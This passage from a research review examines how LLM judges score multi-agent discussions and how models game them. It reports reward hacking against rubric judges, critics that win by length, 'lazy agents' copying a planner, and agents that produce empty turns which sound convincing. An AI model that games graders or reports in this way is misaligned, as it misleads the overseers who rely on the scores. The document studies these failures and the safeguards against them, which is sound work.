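Khatri and colleagues then revised the prompts to produce more of the pattern associated with accurate scoring. Agents had to connect evidence to specific rubric criteria, and the second and third agents could no longer propose scores. Exact accuracy on the same essays rose to 40.3%. The table shows how many of the 360 turns contained each move before and after the revision.

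| Move | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 52 | 225 |
| Agreement | 139 | 159 |
| Objection | 57 | 12 |
| Response to an objection | 43 | 5 |

After the revision, the pattern no longer separated debates with right scores from those with wrong ones. Both groups averaged −0.42 on the first axis, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations between them. The 43 debates that still ended in a wrong score were therefore, on average, further in the direction associated with accuracy than the originally accurate debates, which had averaged −0.21.

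One reading is that the revision fixed a real weakness. Agents that have to name a criterion may check the essay against it more carefully. Once agents do this in every debate, the remaining errors must come from something else, such as misreading the rubric, so the pattern would stop separating the groups.

Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may instead have made every debate sound grounded in the rubric, whether or not its score was right. An agent can decide on a score of 3 first and then find a criterion that fits.

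The rise in accuracy is only weak evidence for the first reading. Seventeen essays went from wrong to right and eight went from right to wrong. If the revision had made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Khatri and colleagues didn't rerun the original prompts, so it's unclear how many scores would have changed anyway. They also didn't test the prompt changes separately, and banning two agents from proposing scores may have helped more than the citations did.

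Both readings could be partly true. Either way, someone could have used the pattern to find wrong scores better than chance before the revision but not afterwards, although most of the scores were still wrong.

### Training on criteria or on influence

Training usually puts more pressure on a score than revising a prompt once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies something close to training on a coding scheme, with a reward that depended on a model judge checking answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, judges using such criteria preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the criteria. This happened even with a strong judge checking the criteria during training. A transactivity code that rewards references and additions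 but leaves out relevance could fail in the same way, however accurately the judge applies it.

A critic can make a judge harder to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematical problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticise solutions, and showed the judge these criticisms, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and declined much less afterwards. But the critic first learned to win almost every time by writing long criticisms. Limiting them to 150 words stopped this but made subtle errors harder to explain.

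Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, rewarded agents for influencing each other rather than for how their messages looked. They studied pairs in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematical problem and the other carries out the steps. An earlier training method, ReMA, rewarded only the final result and had produced "lazy agents", with the second agent often leaving its message blank or copying the planner.

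In one example, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The other agent wrote nothing at first and then repeated 2,520.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how ReMA averages over turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn in the shorter run gets twice the weight. Runs with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. This explanation is incomplete because the same weighting should also penalise short runs more when they fail, although Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite.

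They removed the averaging and added a reward for influence. To measure influence, they hid one message and checked how much less likely the next message became:

*influence = log(probability of the next message) − log(probability with the earlier message hidden)*

The subtraction in the published formula is probably reversed by mistake, because as printed it would reward messages that made the next one less likely. A single measurement depends on exact wording, so the researchers averaged it over messages with nearly the same meaning from other runs. They also rewarded the second agent when discarding its earlier work and starting again helped. Each of these two rewards had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the final answer.

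The next table shows average accuracy (%) on seven mathematical benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Single agent | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The influence reward seems to have contributed to these gains. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 45.3%, and the model also did worse on the three other benchmarks in the comparison.

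The second agent's influence rose during training instead of falling towards zero, but this is weak evidence of better collaboration because the training rewarded influence directly. The gains in accuracy are stronger evidence. A bad message can also get a high influence score. If the planner wrote "The answer is 2,520, repeat it", the next message would depend heavily on that instruction. The larger reward for correct final answers presumably limited this problem, so the study doesn't show that influence would be a safe target on its own.

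Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding each turn using a model that rates reasoning steps. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But they added the rating to a ratio that normally helps limit how much the model changes at each step, and this alone could have destabilised training. ReMA also collapsed in other runs without these ratings.

### Safeguards and their costs

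The easiest way to guard against stock phrases is to require novelty and reference in the same unit. This rejects the first rewrite of turn 5 but still accepts the trivial saving of 200. Coders could also ask whether an addition gives the group a reason to change its choice, its confidence or its next step. This takes longer and requires more judgement, so coders will probably agree less often, and it could penalise useful paraphrases. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related check for training, in which a stronger model examines the evidence in responses to find what the paper calls "Vacuous Credit".

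Keeping the score out of training preserves it as an independent test, but developers then can't use it to improve the agents directly or to choose between prompts. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that all produce transactive turns 50% of the time, and scores 50 independent turns from each. The best prompt will appear to reach about 63% by chance. Scoring new discussions would correct this exaggeration, but it would not reveal whether a prompt had scored highest by producing more stock phrases.

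If developers train on the score, they can check the results with a second judge that isn't used in training. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks how far apart their scores are and what share of the criteria only the training judge marks as satisfied. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout also drops some criteria at random at each step, so the model never trains on the same list twice. But the stronger judge can also be wrong, and if both judges reward the same phrases, the gap between their scores will stay small.

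Changing a peer's reasoning tests whether a reply depends on it. To test turn 5, a researcher could change C's filter price from 100 to 40 and A's total from 1,400 to 1,100, but leave A's conclusion that Y is better. X would now be cheaper over five years. If B still wrote "Building on A's five-year total, Y is better because it costs less", B would be repeating A's conclusion without checking the sum. If B pointed out the mistake, that would be good evidence that it had used A's reasoning.

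The researcher should also make changes that don't matter, such as renaming the pumps, because an unstable agent may change its answer after any edit. Each test needs several extra runs, and someone has to work out what a good reply to the altered message would be, which is much harder for a dispute about values than for a sum. Agents can also be trained towards this test, and those trained on many altered sums might learn to check arithmetic while still ignoring other kinds of argument.

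Humans have to keep checking the judge after the prompts or the agents change, because its error rates can change too. The judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, coded 66% of turns as transactive when the true rate was 60%.

Suppose training makes the agents' empty turns more convincing but doesn't change how often they build on each other's reasoning. If the judge's specificity falls to 0.40, it will code 78% of turns as transactive. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 80%, which is 20 points above the true rate, which hasn't changed. Finding the error would require people to code new turns.

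Coding 200 turns at each of ten training stages means coding 2,000 turns by hand. Developers could reduce this work by using a second model judge between human checks and having people code extra turns where the two judges disagree. People would still need to code a random sample, because both judges may accept the same empty turns. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges too. Coders therefore need to trace what a turn takes from earlier messages rather than judge it by how thoughtful it sounds.
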